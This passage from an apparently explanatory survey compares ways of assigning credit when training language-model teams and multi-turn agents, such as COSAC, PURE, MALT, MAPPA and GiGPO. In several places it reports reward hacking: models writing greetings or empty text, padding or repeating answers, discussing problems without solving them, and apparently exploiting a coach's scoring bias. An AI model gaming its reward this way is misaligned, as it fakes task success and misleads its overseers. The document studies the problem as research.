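The solver writes a full solution 80% of the time after a detailed plan and 40% of the time after a brief one. The direct effect of a detailed plan is 0.1 − 0.05 = +0.05. The solver's expected score is 0.62 after a detailed plan and 0.46 after a brief one, which average to 0.54. The indirect effect of a detailed plan is therefore 0.62 − 0.54 = +0.08. The detailed plan's total advantage is 0.05 + 0.08 = +0.13, and most of it comes from what the solver does next.

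COSAC updates the agents in the order they act. When it updates the planner, the solver hasn't changed yet, so the solver's new continuations match its behaviour in the original runs. COSAC therefore doesn't need the reweighting whose noise compounds as the team grows.

### When a sum isn't enough

The formula assumes that each message adds the same amount regardless of the other messages. The earlier game with odd and even numbers, an XOR task, violates that assumption, because an odd number is correct if it follows an odd one and wrong if it follows an even one.

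Scores for pairs of actions, which predicted the rewards of that game much better, also help in training. In a test with equal numbers of reward calls, average regret on this game was 0.144 with separate scores, 0.104 with a shared reward and 0.084 with pair scores. The drawback is that there are more pair scores to estimate from the same runs. When the reward really was a sum, regret rose from 0.160 with separate scores to 0.183 with pair scores, which was still better than the shared reward's 0.215.

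In language-model teams, the value of one agent's choice often depends on what another agent chooses. For example, a plan in metric units works well with a solver that uses metric units, but neither agent's choice of units is good or bad on its own.

### COSAC on questions and code

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC with four small agents, based on Qwen3-0.6B, on ten science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each agent read the earlier answers and then gave its own. The categories were the answer letters. They tried three versions of the reward. The first was the fraction of agents that were right. The second rewarded the team only if the most common answer was right, and gave more if more agents agreed on it. The third was an equal mixture of the first two.

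| Team reward | Average during training, MAGRPO | Average during training, COSAC | Final, MAGRPO | Final, COSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.838 | 0.910 |
| Equal mixture | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.738 | 0.757 | 0.922 | 0.903 |

COSAC had a higher average than MAGRPO during training in all three versions. With individual correctness, MAGRPO finished slightly higher, though the error bars overlap. COSAC's formula should have fitted that version best, because the reward is exactly a sum over agents. Its larger leads came with the two rewards that aren't sums, which suggests that its usefulness here doesn't come from a perfect fit.

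One run shows the appeal of crediting each agent separately. The question was which of air, ice, sand and water spreads out to fill a larger container. The agents answered air, water, water and air. MAGRPO gave all four an advantage of −0.016, while COSAC gave them +0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and +0.138. But the first agent got a positive advantage even though it had also written that "only a solid expands to fill space", because COSAC scored the answer letter and not the reasoning.

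The experiment also provides little evidence about learning in general, because it measures how fast a team settles on the right answer to one question. Each training run repeated a single question 25 times, and the researchers chose questions on which the agents initially disagreed.

The second test used Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. A planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finalizer worked in sequence, and the team reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. Free text has no answer letters, so a separate model turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The method then grouped similar messages into four to eight bins per agent. This version also used pair scores.

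COSAC's average reward during training was 0.948, against 0.867 for MAGRPO, which is 61% less regret. The difference in reward was borderline significant, and 81% of it came from one of the ten tasks, converting degrees to radians, where COSAC averaged 0.964 and MAGRPO 0.305. Without that task, the reduction in regret is 24%. COSAC did better on four of the ten tasks, worse on four and the same on two.

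COSAC also had four times MAGRPO's learning rate. Deshmukh and colleagues chose this because COSAC's advantages are only about a quarter as large with four agents. The correction is reasonable, but some of COSAC's faster learning could still come from the higher rate, and the researchers did not tune either method on these tasks.

### What a predicted score can claim

COSAC's formula and a trained critic can both predict rewards incorrectly. Whether an error harms training depends on how the prediction is used. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that subtracting a prediction leaves the average update correct as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's own message.

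A critic that takes only the problem as input can therefore give scores that are far too low and, at worst, make training noisier. But if a critic also takes the plan as input and scores long plans 0.3 too high, using its score as the plan's credit will train the system to write longer plans.

Ben-Gal and Tong also propose a critic that learns from ordinary training runs, with a random selection of the agents' messages hidden from it. The critic thus learns to predict the reward from any combination of messages. To credit an agent, the program subtracts the critic's prediction without that agent's message from the actual reward. In a chain, the program must also hide the later agents' messages, because they depend on what this agent wrote.

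Some methods use a general-purpose language model as the critic. LLM-MCA (2025) prompts a language model to split the team's reward into a number for each agent. LangMARL (2026) has a language model describe the agents' contributions in words and uses the description to improve the agents' instructions.

Such a critic can read the whole record, so it may notice that the solver ignored the plan or that the checker introduced an error, which no formula with a few categories could do. But the record includes the agent's message and everything that followed from it, so Ben-Gal and Tong's guarantee doesn't cover the critic's scores, and an agent could learn to write messages that merely look useful to the critic.

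The score is also a guess about runs that never took place. The record doesn't contain the other plan's outcome, and in cases like the cached file, even a perfect reader couldn't work it out from the record. A critic's explanation may be convincing but wrong about what would have happened.

Researchers can check the language model's scores with the test that Chen and colleagues applied to their trained critic. The model ranks a sample of messages against alternatives, and the researchers compare its rankings with the results of fresh continuations. Until someone has done this for the task at hand, the scores are best described as unverified estimates of who helped.

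### Re-running, fitting or predicting

Each method saves on something different:

| Method | Extra text | Extra final rewards | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Alternatives and all later messages | One per continuation | Chance, and state missing from the record |
| COSAC | Later messages | None | Coarse categories and missing interactions |
| Trained critic | None after training | None after training | Wrong predictions |
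| Language-model critic | One judgement per run or message | None | Wrong or exploitable judgements |

C3 needs much more computation in long chains. Crediting every message in a 3-agent run, with four alternatives per message and four continuations per alternative, takes 60 new messages and 36 final rewards, since the last agent's messages need no continuation. A 10-agent run takes 148 rewards and 760 messages, because each continuation of an early message has to run all the agents after it.

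COSAC requires fewer reward calculations than scoring every continuation would, but it doesn't reduce the amount of text generated. In the Python experiment, each update started from 12 runs of four messages each, 48 in total. Four continuations per agent and run added another 288 messages, although the program scored only the original 12 runs. If generating text takes most of the compute and checking an answer takes almost none, as in maths, COSAC has no obvious efficiency advantage over C3.

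The two papers' results for C3 seem to conflict. C3 beat MAGRPO in Chen and colleagues' training, but in the simulated games of Deshmukh and colleagues, it had about twice the regret of a shared reward with the same number of reward calls. The difference comes at least partly from how each paper uses those calls. The nested tree uses the same eight rewards to evaluate both agents. The version in the games first does complete runs and then uses more calls on separate continuations for each agent, which leaves fewer updates. For the ARC questions, it had only two initial runs per update, while the other methods had eight. Neither result shows which method is better when each is implemented as well as possible.

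Estimating credit from existing data can also add more noise than it removes. Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on teams in which three agents answer a maths problem separately and a router picks one answer. Only the picked answer gets a reward. Subtracting the exact result the team would get without an agent cut the noise in the training updates to 0.37 times that of a shared reward. When they estimated that result from the picked answers alone, the noise was 1.9 times as high early in training and 15.4 times as high later. Their estimate divided by the probability of picking an answer, so an answer with a 1% chance of being picked was given 100 times the weight when the router picked it.

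A version without that division had 0.73 times the noise of a shared reward, but it did not train three agents any better, raising accuracy by 3.3 points compared with 4.6 for the shared reward. With nine agents and a router that picked at random, the original estimate had low enough noise to help. It did better than the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons and still worked at a learning rate where four of ten agents trained on the shared reward collapsed. This fits the earlier finding that a shared score is hard to beat in small teams. The result may not carry over to GRPO, since dividing by the standard deviation made the less noisy version noisier than the shared reward.

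One needn't choose a single method for every message. Ben-Gal and Tong suggest estimating all the credits cheaply, then re-running a random selection to correct them. If the program re-runs a message with probability *p*,

corrected credit = estimate + (re-run result − estimate) / *p*

and if it doesn't, the estimate stands. Suppose the estimate is 0.2, re-running gives 0.5, and *p* is 1/4. The corrected credit is 1.4 a quarter of the time and 0.2 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The correction removes the bias but adds noise, so it matters which messages get the re-runs.

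The best probability of a re-run rises with the message's influence on the update and with the likely error of its estimate. It falls with the square root of the re-run's cost, so a re-run that costs four times as much should happen half as often. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so Ben-Gal and Tong spent a fifth of the budget on a random pilot to learn where they were large.

The pilot method was tested on stored answers from the routed teams, with enough budget to check a quarter of the cases. It left 76% less squared error than checking a random quarter, because the router's small probabilities showed where the estimates were likely to be wrong. Without a useful signal like this, the pilot method left 19% more error than random checking. A team made up of a planner, solver and checker has no router, so the method would need some other sign of which estimates to distrust.

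## Scoring each step or role, and combining the scores

C3 and COSAC infer the value of each message from the final reward. A designer can also score the steps directly, for example with a reward model that judges each line of a solution. These scores, called process rewards, can reward a good plan even when the run fails. But the training program still needs a rule for combining the scores, and a bad rule can ruin training.

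### Sum, mean, product or minimum

Suppose two runs have four steps each. Run A scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and run B scores 0.7 throughout.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Preferred run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.9 | 2.8 | A |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.7 | A |
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.7 | A |
| Product | 0.146 | 0.240 | B |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.7 | B |

Which run is better depends on the task. In a calculation, one wrong step usually ruins the answer, so B is probably better. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, and errors are independent, the product is the probability that the whole run is correct. In a report with four separate parts, one weak part doesn't spoil the others, so the mean makes more sense. Using the last score alone works if the reward model judges everything written so far, not only the final step.

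The sum and the mean can also reward a run for adding easy steps, but the minimum cannot, because an extra step never raises it. Suppose run A adds ten trivial steps, such as restating the problem, and each scores 0.95. Its sum rises from 2.9 to 12.4 and its mean from 0.725 to 0.886, but its minimum stays at 0.2. Zhang lists this kind of step padding as a main risk of process rewards.

Taking the minimum of the step scores has the opposite weakness. It favours short runs, even when more work would help, because each extra step is another chance of a low score.

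### PURE: training on the worst step

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace this sum with the minimum. In their method, PURE, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, and later steps get zero.

PURE's reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. On such a scale, run A might score +0.8, +0.8, −0.6 and +0.8. Before any baseline, the credits are:

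| Step | Score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | +0.8 | +0.8 | 0 |

Summing the scores gives the wrong step positive credit because a good step follows it. Taking the minimum instead penalizes the two correct steps before the error as well, as would happen if the program checked only the final answer.

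PURE doesn't need a new training algorithm. It reweights the scores and then adds them up as usual:

weighted score = score × exp(−score / *T*) / (sum of exp(−score / *T*) over all steps)

Low scores get large weights. With *T* at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the third step in this example gets almost all the weight.

Cheng and colleagues trained their reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged individual steps of maths solutions. They then used it to train single models on about 8,000 maths problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five benchmarks:

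| Training reward | Outcome of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 39.5% |
| Process rewards, sum | Collapsed at step 25 | About 30% at step 80 |
| Final answers only | Stable | 48.3% |
| Process rewards, minimum | Reward hacking from step 270 | 49.3% |
| Process rewards, minimum, with answer checks on a tenth of the problems | Stable | 53.3% |

Training on the summed step scores collapsed with or without the answer checks, because steps that discussed how to approach a problem scored higher than steps that tried to solve it. The model's text showed that it had learned to discuss problems without solving them.

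This is strong evidence against the sum, at least with this reward model. The evidence for process rewards over answer checks is weaker, because most of the lead in the last row comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Without AMC23, the three trained models that didn't collapse average between 45.3% and 46.0%. But the combination also had the highest average with two other base models, and process rewards reached the same accuracy on MATH500 in about 30% of the training steps.

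Using the minimum step score also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In every experiment that used process rewards alone, the model eventually wrote things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it scores a greeting without information about whether a solution follows. A greeting contains no mathematical error, so its lowest step score is high.

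When Cheng and colleagues used a baseline that penalized runs with more steps, the model put everything into one step. In another experiment, with doubled process rewards and some answer checks, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The checker accepted them, the reward model did not detect the repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

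### When a later step corrects an earlier one

Taking the minimum score is a poor rule for a team with a checker. If the solver's calculation scores 0.2 and the checker then corrects it, the run's minimum cannot rise above 0.2, however good the correction is. PURE's rule also gives the checker zero credit because the checker acted after the worst step, even though the team submits a correct answer. The score for an error should therefore depend on whether any agent corrected it.

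Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, try to build this into the reward model itself. Their Hierarchical Reward Model learns from single steps and from pairs of consecutive steps. "Hierarchical" refers to these two sizes of text, not to a chain of command. Each pair gets a label from the human judgements of its two steps:

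| Earlier step | Later step | Label for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good |
| Good | Neutral or bad | Bad |
| Neutral or bad | Good | Good |
| Neutral or bad | Neutral or bad | Bad |

In every row, the pair takes the later step's label, with neutral counted as bad. An error followed by a correction therefore counts as good, but so does an error followed by any other step the annotators rated good, because the rule does not check whether the later step repaired anything. The rule also covers only neighbouring steps, so it does not help when a checker finds an error five messages later. After training, the model still scores one step at a time.

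Wang and colleagues tested the model by having Qwen2.5-72B-Math write several candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. They compared this with an ordinary process reward model, and with an outcome reward model that chose among complete solutions:

| Number of candidates | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Hierarchical Reward Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
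| 4 | 67.7% | 64.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 65.5% | 61.1% | 74.4% |
| 16 | 65.5% | 58.8% | 80.0% |
| 24 | 63.3% | 57.7% | 80.0% |

The ordinary process reward model did worse with more candidates, possibly because a larger set is more likely to include a bad step with a mistakenly high score. All the accuracies are multiples of 1/90, so the test set probably had 90 problems. The lead at 24 candidates would then be 20 problems, which is too large to be due to chance.

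The advantage was smaller when the training labels came from an automatic search instead of people. With 512 candidates, the Hierarchical Reward Model scored 73.6% on MATH500 and the ordinary model scored 68.8%. On the easier GSM8K, the scores were 92.6% and 91.8%. The ordinary model also improved with more candidates in these tests, so its decline in the table is not a general property of process rewards.

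Wang and colleagues didn't use the model as a reward in reinforcement learning, citing limited computing power. Choosing among a fixed model's candidates is an easier test than training, because a model in training can learn to exploit the scores. PURE's reward model also did well at choosing among candidates, but training with it still led to reward hacking.

### MALT: passing results back to each role

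A role's score can come from the team's final result instead of a separate judge. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) trains a team of a generator that answers a question, a verifier that criticizes the answer, and a refiner that writes the final version.

For each question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final versions for each critique. Each of the 27 final versions scores 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A critique's value is the average score of its three final versions, and an answer's value is the average score of the nine final versions that follow from it.

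Suppose an answer gets three critiques, each leading to three final versions, of which 3, 1 and 1 are correct. The critiques are worth 1, 0.33 and 0.33, and the answer is worth their average, 5/9 or 0.56. A wrong first answer can therefore get a high value if the team usually repairs it, which isn't possible when scores are combined by taking the minimum.

MALT then labels each output good if its value is above 0.5 and bad otherwise. Each agent first learns to imitate its own good outputs. The verifier and refiner then learn from pairs of good and bad outputs for the same input, which makes the good output more likely relative to the bad one. MALT has no separate reward model for each role, although Zhang's survey describes it as having one.

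The labels lose information. A critique that leads to success 60% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding at most once in three tries and so being labeled "bad". On a hard question, answers worth 0.1 and 0.4 are both labeled bad, so they don't form a training pair. The values are also estimated with the untrained team, and a critique that confused the untrained refiner might help the trained one.

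With Llama-3.1-8B, the results were as follows, in percent. "Three votes" means that the system ran three times and gave the most common answer.

| Benchmark | Single model, one run | Untrained team, one run | MALT, one run | Untrained team, three votes | MALT, three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.50 | 51.75 | 52.25 | 53.50 | 57.25 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.50 | 77.50 | 77.50 | 79.00 | 81.50 |
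| GSM8K | 84.25 | 84.75 | 83.50 | 87.00 | 90.50 |

The abstract's relative gains of 15.66%, 9.40% and 7.42% compare the last column with the first, so they include the benefits of voting and of using a team. Training added 2.5 to 3.75 points with voting and almost nothing without it. Motwani and colleagues say that the trained agents sometimes hallucinated and that voting filtered out these errors. Replacing any one trained agent with its untrained version lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks.

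### MAPPA: a coach for every action

MALT needs known answers and 27 final versions per question. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) instead uses a stronger language model, called a coach, to score every action from 0 to 10. The coach sees the agent's role, what the agent read, what it did and what its tools returned. If the last agent can't find a file that the first agent should have saved, the coach is supposed to give the low score to the first agent. For the last action of a run, the coach can also see the correct answer or the measured quality of the result.

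MAPPA credits an action with the sum of the scores from that action to the end of the run, then normalizes these sums across all agents in the batch. If three agents act once each, one after another, and all score 0.7 after rescaling, their sums are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.7, which become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The advantages differ even though all three agents did equally well. Giving each agent its own baseline, as Dr. MAS does, would remove this offset. Summing the scores can also reward agents for adding unnecessary turns, which MAPPA limits by capping the number of turns.

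On maths, a Problem Solver, a Code Executor and a Verifier worked in sequence:

| Model | AMC, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9% → 78.1% | 24.2% → 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.1% → 85.9% | 49.2% → 66.7% |

The test sets had 32 and 30 problems, and the largest gain corresponds to about five problems. Each model had one training run, and Li and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each test. More importantly, they did not train the same team with a shared reward. The results show that training with a coach can help, but not that it works better than scoring the final answer.

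The other experiment used data science tasks, with one agent preparing the data, another building a model and a third making the predictions. On six held-out tasks with four attempts each, the success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7%, then fell to 58.3% with further training. The abstract also reports quality gains of up to 47%, a figure for prediction error on numerical tasks that counts each failed run as a 50% error. Among successful runs, the error fell only from 7.1% to 6.9%.

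Later, success on tasks that involve predicting a number stayed at 87.5%, while success on tasks that involve sorting items into categories fell from 56.2% back to 43.8%. The coach gave all three agents higher scores on the numerical tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference. But the numerical tasks also had a higher success rate before training, so some of the difference in scores may have been deserved. Comparing actions only with others on the same task would remove the difference in scores, whether or not it was deserved.

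One of the agents could also be the coach, but then the agents could raise their rewards by changing the scores instead of improving the work.

### Optimas: local rewards that track the system's result

*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) learns the local scores from what happens later in the run. Its systems include parts that are not language models, such as search tools. Training can change prompts, numerical settings and the choice of model, as well as a model's parameters. Each trainable component has its own reward model. To save memory, the reward models share one underlying language model and differ only in the last layer.

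The local reward must satisfy a condition Wu and colleagues call local–global alignment. If the reward ranks one output above another for the same input, the whole system must perform at least as well on average with the higher-ranked output. This is Wolpert and Tumer's requirement that a reward be factored, applied to a learned reward.

To get training data for one component, the program

1. runs the system up to that component and saves the record;
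2. samples two outputs from the component;
3. runs the later components several times after each output and averages the final scores;
4. trains the local reward model to prefer the output with the higher average.

Optimas's comparison is much like C3's, but C3 uses its averages directly as training signals, while Optimas uses such averages to train a reward model. That model can then score many new outputs without running the rest of the system.

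Despite the saving, the reward models need updating as the components change. Suppose the planner's reward model has learned to score detailed plans higher because the solver is weak. Once the solver improves, brief plans may work just as well. Changing the planner also gives the solver inputs that its reward model wasn't trained on. Optimas therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and updates the reward models. It keeps a change to a component only if the whole system's score improves on a small validation set.

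Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieved an average relative improvement of 11.92% over strong baselines on five systems, including product recommendation and medical analysis. It was the only method they tested that improved all five. They also prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas converges to a point where changing any single component would not help. As with a Nash equilibrium, changing two components together might still improve the system.

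The alignment condition does not cover comparisons between components. A plan's local reward of 0.8 and a solution's local reward of 0.6 are on different scales, so their sum has no clear meaning.

### When a good result rewards a bad component

Yao, Li and Shen (2026), in *HieraMAS*, give a direct argument for mixing local and team rewards. If the solver gets the answer wrong and another agent repairs it, the team reward is positive. Training on that reward makes the solver's mistake more likely. They propose

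mixed reward = *α* × local reward + (1 − *α*) × team reward

where *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the local reward is negative and the team reward is positive. The mixed reward is negative, as it should be for a failing component, only if

*α* > team reward / (team reward − local reward)

In one HieraMAS example, the team reward is +0.92 and the mixed reward with *α* = 0.5 is −0.23, which implies a local reward of −1.38. The mixed reward is negative when *α*, the weight on the local reward, exceeds 0.92 / 2.30 = 0.4, so a weight of 0.5 is enough. For a milder failure, with a local reward of −0.2 and a team reward of +1, *α* would have to exceed 0.83. With rewards of exactly −1 and +1, a weight of 0.5 gives a mixed reward of zero. HieraMAS avoids this by including token cost in the rewards, which makes failures worse than −1 and successes worth less than +1.

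The argument is correct for a single run, but it doesn't show that the team reward trains the component in the wrong direction on average. The checker that approved solutions unread also got a positive advantage in most of its runs, yet training still favoured real checks. If the other agents always repair the solver's mistakes, those mistakes don't affect the team's result, so the team reward gives no reason to change the solver. The local term adds the separate goal of making the solver right on its own. This is sensible if repairs are expensive or unreliable, but it could penalize a rough draft that helps the team.

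Scoring each component also requires a way to tell whether its output is right. HieraMAS compares each component's output with the correct answer, which works for a solver's answer but not for a plan or a critique. Yao and colleagues therefore set *α* to 0 for planners and critics, so those roles get only the team reward.

HieraMAS trains a small selector that decides which model fills each position, and then a classifier that chooses which agents read each other's output, without training the language models themselves. Its average accuracy across three benchmarks was 94.61%, compared with 92.78% for a team in which every agent reads every other agent's output. The main ablations removed the model selection and the choice of connections, but not the local reward, so they don't show how much the mixture of rewards contributed.

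### How a process reward drowns the team reward

A process reward added to the team reward needs a weight, and even a small weight can be too large. Suppose a correct run has 4 steps, a wrong run has 12, and every step scores 0.7. The team reward is 1 for a correct run and 0 for a wrong one, and the process reward has a weight of 0.2.

| Run | Team reward | With the sum of step scores | With the mean of step scores |
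|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4 steps | 1 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Wrong, 12 steps | 0 | 1.68 | 0.14 |

Summing the step scores gives the wrong run a higher reward because it is longer. If each step score lies between 0 and 1, using the mean or minimum keeps the process part of the reward from exceeding its weight, so any weight below 1 guarantees that a correct run scores higher than a wrong one.

GRPO can undo this protection. Suppose all four runs in a sampling group are correct, with mean step scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71. The team reward is the same for all four, so only the process reward varies. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns the 0.01 difference into advantages of −1 and +1. Giving the process reward a weight of 0.001 would not change this, because the division cancels the weight. In the running example, all four runs succeed in about 41% of sampling groups, and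 in those groups the process reward alone would determine what the agents learn. MAGRPO leaves out the division, so the difference stays small.

According to Zhang, a dense process reward typically dominates the updates, and the agents drift towards maximizing it instead of the task reward.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

There is a way to add intermediate rewards without changing which behaviour is best. It starts by giving every point in a run a number, called its potential, such as an estimate of the chance of success. Each message then earns a bonus:

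bonus = *γ* × potential after the message − potential before it

Here *γ* is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. With *γ* = 1, the bonuses for one run of the planner, solver and checker might be:

| Point in the run | Potential | Bonus for the latest message |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | – |
| After the plan | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| After the solution | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| End | 0 | −0.7 |

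The bonuses add up to −0.5. Each potential between the start and the end is added once and subtracted once, so the total is always the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always 0, every run from the same start gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which behaviour is best, even if the potentials are badly wrong. A padding message that leaves the potential unchanged gets no bonus.

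Because of this guarantee, the bonuses have no effect in GRPO with one advantage per run. They add the same constant to every run in the sampling group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The bonuses matter only if a method credits messages separately. In that case, the bonuses from the solver's turn onwards add up to −0.6, so the solver's credit is the team reward minus 0.6. The potential then acts as a baseline, as a critic's value estimate does.

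The guarantee fails in several common situations:

- Most process rewards aren't differences in potential. A coach's score of 7 out of 10 for a message is not cancelled by anything later, so more messages can mean more reward.
- If the final potential isn't fixed at 0, the team also earns a reward for ending in a state that merely looks promising.
- If the program sets negative bonuses to zero, a team can earn reward by breaking something and repairing it again and again.
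- If each agent gets only its own bonus, the terms no longer cancel for that agent. The planner would then learn to write plans that raise the estimate, whether or not they help the team.
- If the program updates the estimates during a run, it may add one value for a point and later subtract another.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers only which behaviour is best. Training can still be slow or settle on something worse.

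### Weights set by hand

Most designs therefore depend on choosing good weights, such as the three in SHARP's reward. Some orchestrators get temporary bonuses whose weights fall to zero during training. In every mixed reward that Zhang reviewed up to May 2026, the designers had set the weights by hand, and none of the systems adjusted them in response to how strongly each part of the reward was affecting training.

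Zhang suggests adapting methods from other areas of machine learning that balance the sizes of competing gradients. This could stop a process reward from dominating just because it arrives more often. But the rewards shouldn't necessarily have equal influence, and a balancing method could also amplify a score that hardly varies, as GRPO does when it divides by the standard deviation.

Zhang also noticed that reported gains over a method's own baseline tend to be smaller for methods with many reward components than for methods with few. This may be because each extra component gives the agents something else to exploit. But the papers use different tasks, models and baselines, so Zhang treats this as a hypothesis.

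## Two-level training of one agent over many turns

A single agent working on a long task has the same credit problem as a team. ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, gives an agent up to 50 turns for tasks such as cleaning a cup and putting it in a cabinet. At each turn, the agent reads a short description of its surroundings and writes a command, usually after some reasoning. A run can exceed 20,000 tokens, and the reward for success comes only at the end. The training method must therefore assign credit to individual turns and to the words within them.

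GRPO does neither, because it gives every token in a run the same advantage. A critic that estimates a value for every token could separate them, but information about the result would have to travel back through thousands of predictions. Two-level methods shorten that path by first assigning credit to larger units, such as turns or subgoals.

### ArCHer: a critic for whole turns

ArCHer is an early method of this kind for language models. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, train it as follows:

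1. The agent attempts tasks, and the program stores every turn, including those from earlier versions of the agent.
2. A critic learns to predict the total future reward if the agent writes a particular message in a particular situation. It also learns to predict the average over the messages the agent would normally write there.
3. The difference between these two predictions is the turn's advantage.
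4. The agent writes new messages for the stored situations, and the critic's advantage serves as the reward for each message.

The last step is ordinary single-answer training, except that the critic replaces the reward model. This step needs no further interaction with the website or game.

Suppose the agent is playing Twenty Questions and loses one point per turn until it guesses a hidden word. The critic predicts an average future score of −12 from the current position, but −10 if the agent asks "Is it alive?", so the question's advantage is +2. In ArCHer's basic form, every word of the question gets +2, which identifies the important turn without separating its important words from the rest. An optional second baseline predicts the turn's advantage from the words written so far. If it predicts +0.5 after "Is it", then "alive" gets 2 − 0.5 = +1.5.

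Zhou and colleagues tested this on Twenty Questions with 157 possible words, using GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to raise its average score above −17, and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, which is the basis for their claim of a hundredfold gain in efficiency. But an agent that never guesses the word scores about −20, so the comparison shows how quickly each method rises slightly above the worst score, not how quickly it learns to play well. ArCHer also reuses old runs, which PPO discards, so the two levels may not account for the whole gain.

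Later methods have changed both parts of this design. GiGPO replaces the critic with comparisons between runs, while HiPER keeps a critic but assigns credit to subgoals that last several turns. GiGPO is now a common baseline, and *State2State* (2026) uses it as a ready-made training method.

### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

When an agent attempts a task several times, it often passes through the same situation more than once. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences. Their method, GiGPO, first compares whole runs, as GRPO does. It then collects all the actions that the agent took from an identical state and compares the rewards that followed. The two results are added:

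advantage of an action = advantage of its run + *ω* × advantage among actions from the same state

The weight *ω* was 1 in all their experiments. The second comparison uses discounted rewards, so later successes count for less.

Suppose an agent attempts a shopping task four times. Three runs reach the same page of search results and choose different links. The reward is 1 for buying the right product, and each turn of delay multiplies it by 0.9. Both advantages here are differences from the mean, not divided by the standard deviation.

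| Run | Link chosen on the page | What followed | Discounted reward | Run advantage | Action advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First product | Success 2 turns later | 0.81 | +0.5 | +0.36 | +0.86 |
| 2 | Second product | Success 6 turns later, after a new search | 0.53 | +0.5 | +0.08 | +0.58 |
| 3 | Next page | Failure | 0 | −0.5 | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| 4 | Never reached the page | Failure | – | −0.5 | – | −0.5 |

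GRPO would give the first two links the same credit. GiGPO gives the first more credit, but only because of the discount; without it, both would get an action advantage of +0.33. Favoring speed makes sense in a shop, but it could penalize an agent for a slow but useful check.

C3 gets similar comparisons by restoring a saved state and sampling alternatives. GiGPO needs no extra generated text, and its extra calculations took about half a second in a six-minute training cycle. However, it can only make comparisons at states that happen to recur. Fewer than 35% of the states in ALFWorld training appeared only once, but many of the repeats came from an untrained agent going in circles.

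These are the success rates, in percent, averaged over three training runs. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.1 million products.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, dividing by the standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, without the division | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

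GiGPO's lead over GRPO is large in every column. Its lead over PPO is less certain, because other papers report much higher PPO scores with the same 1.5B model on ALFWorld. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.2%, and *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.5%, almost as high as GiGPO. Their GRPO scores, 71.1% and 75.5%, are close to the one in the table. *StraTA* used 32 runs per task for GRPO instead of eight, so comparing more whole runs doesn't seem to close the gap with GiGPO.

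### HGPO: the same state with a different history

Two runs can look identical at one moment but have different histories. Suppose two household agents see the same description of a closed fridge, but only one is already holding the cup it needs to cool. That agent should open the fridge, while the other should keep searching. If the first succeeds and the second fails, GiGPO gives the second agent's search a negative action advantage, even if searching was its best option.

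He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, call this mismatch historical context inconsistency. The prompt differs too, because their agents read the last few turns as well as the current state. They compared GiGPO's advantages with those from steps where both the state and the recent history matched, and found clear differences. GRPO's advantages differed more.

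Their method, HGPO, makes several comparisons for each step. The first includes every step with the same current state, as in GiGPO. The next also requires the previous state to match, the one after that the previous two, and so on up to *K* earlier states. Each set of steps therefore lies inside the one before it. The final advantage is a weighted sum, in which the comparison with *k* matching earlier states has the weight

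(*k* + 1)^*α* / sum of (*j* + 1)^*α* for *j* from 0 to *K*

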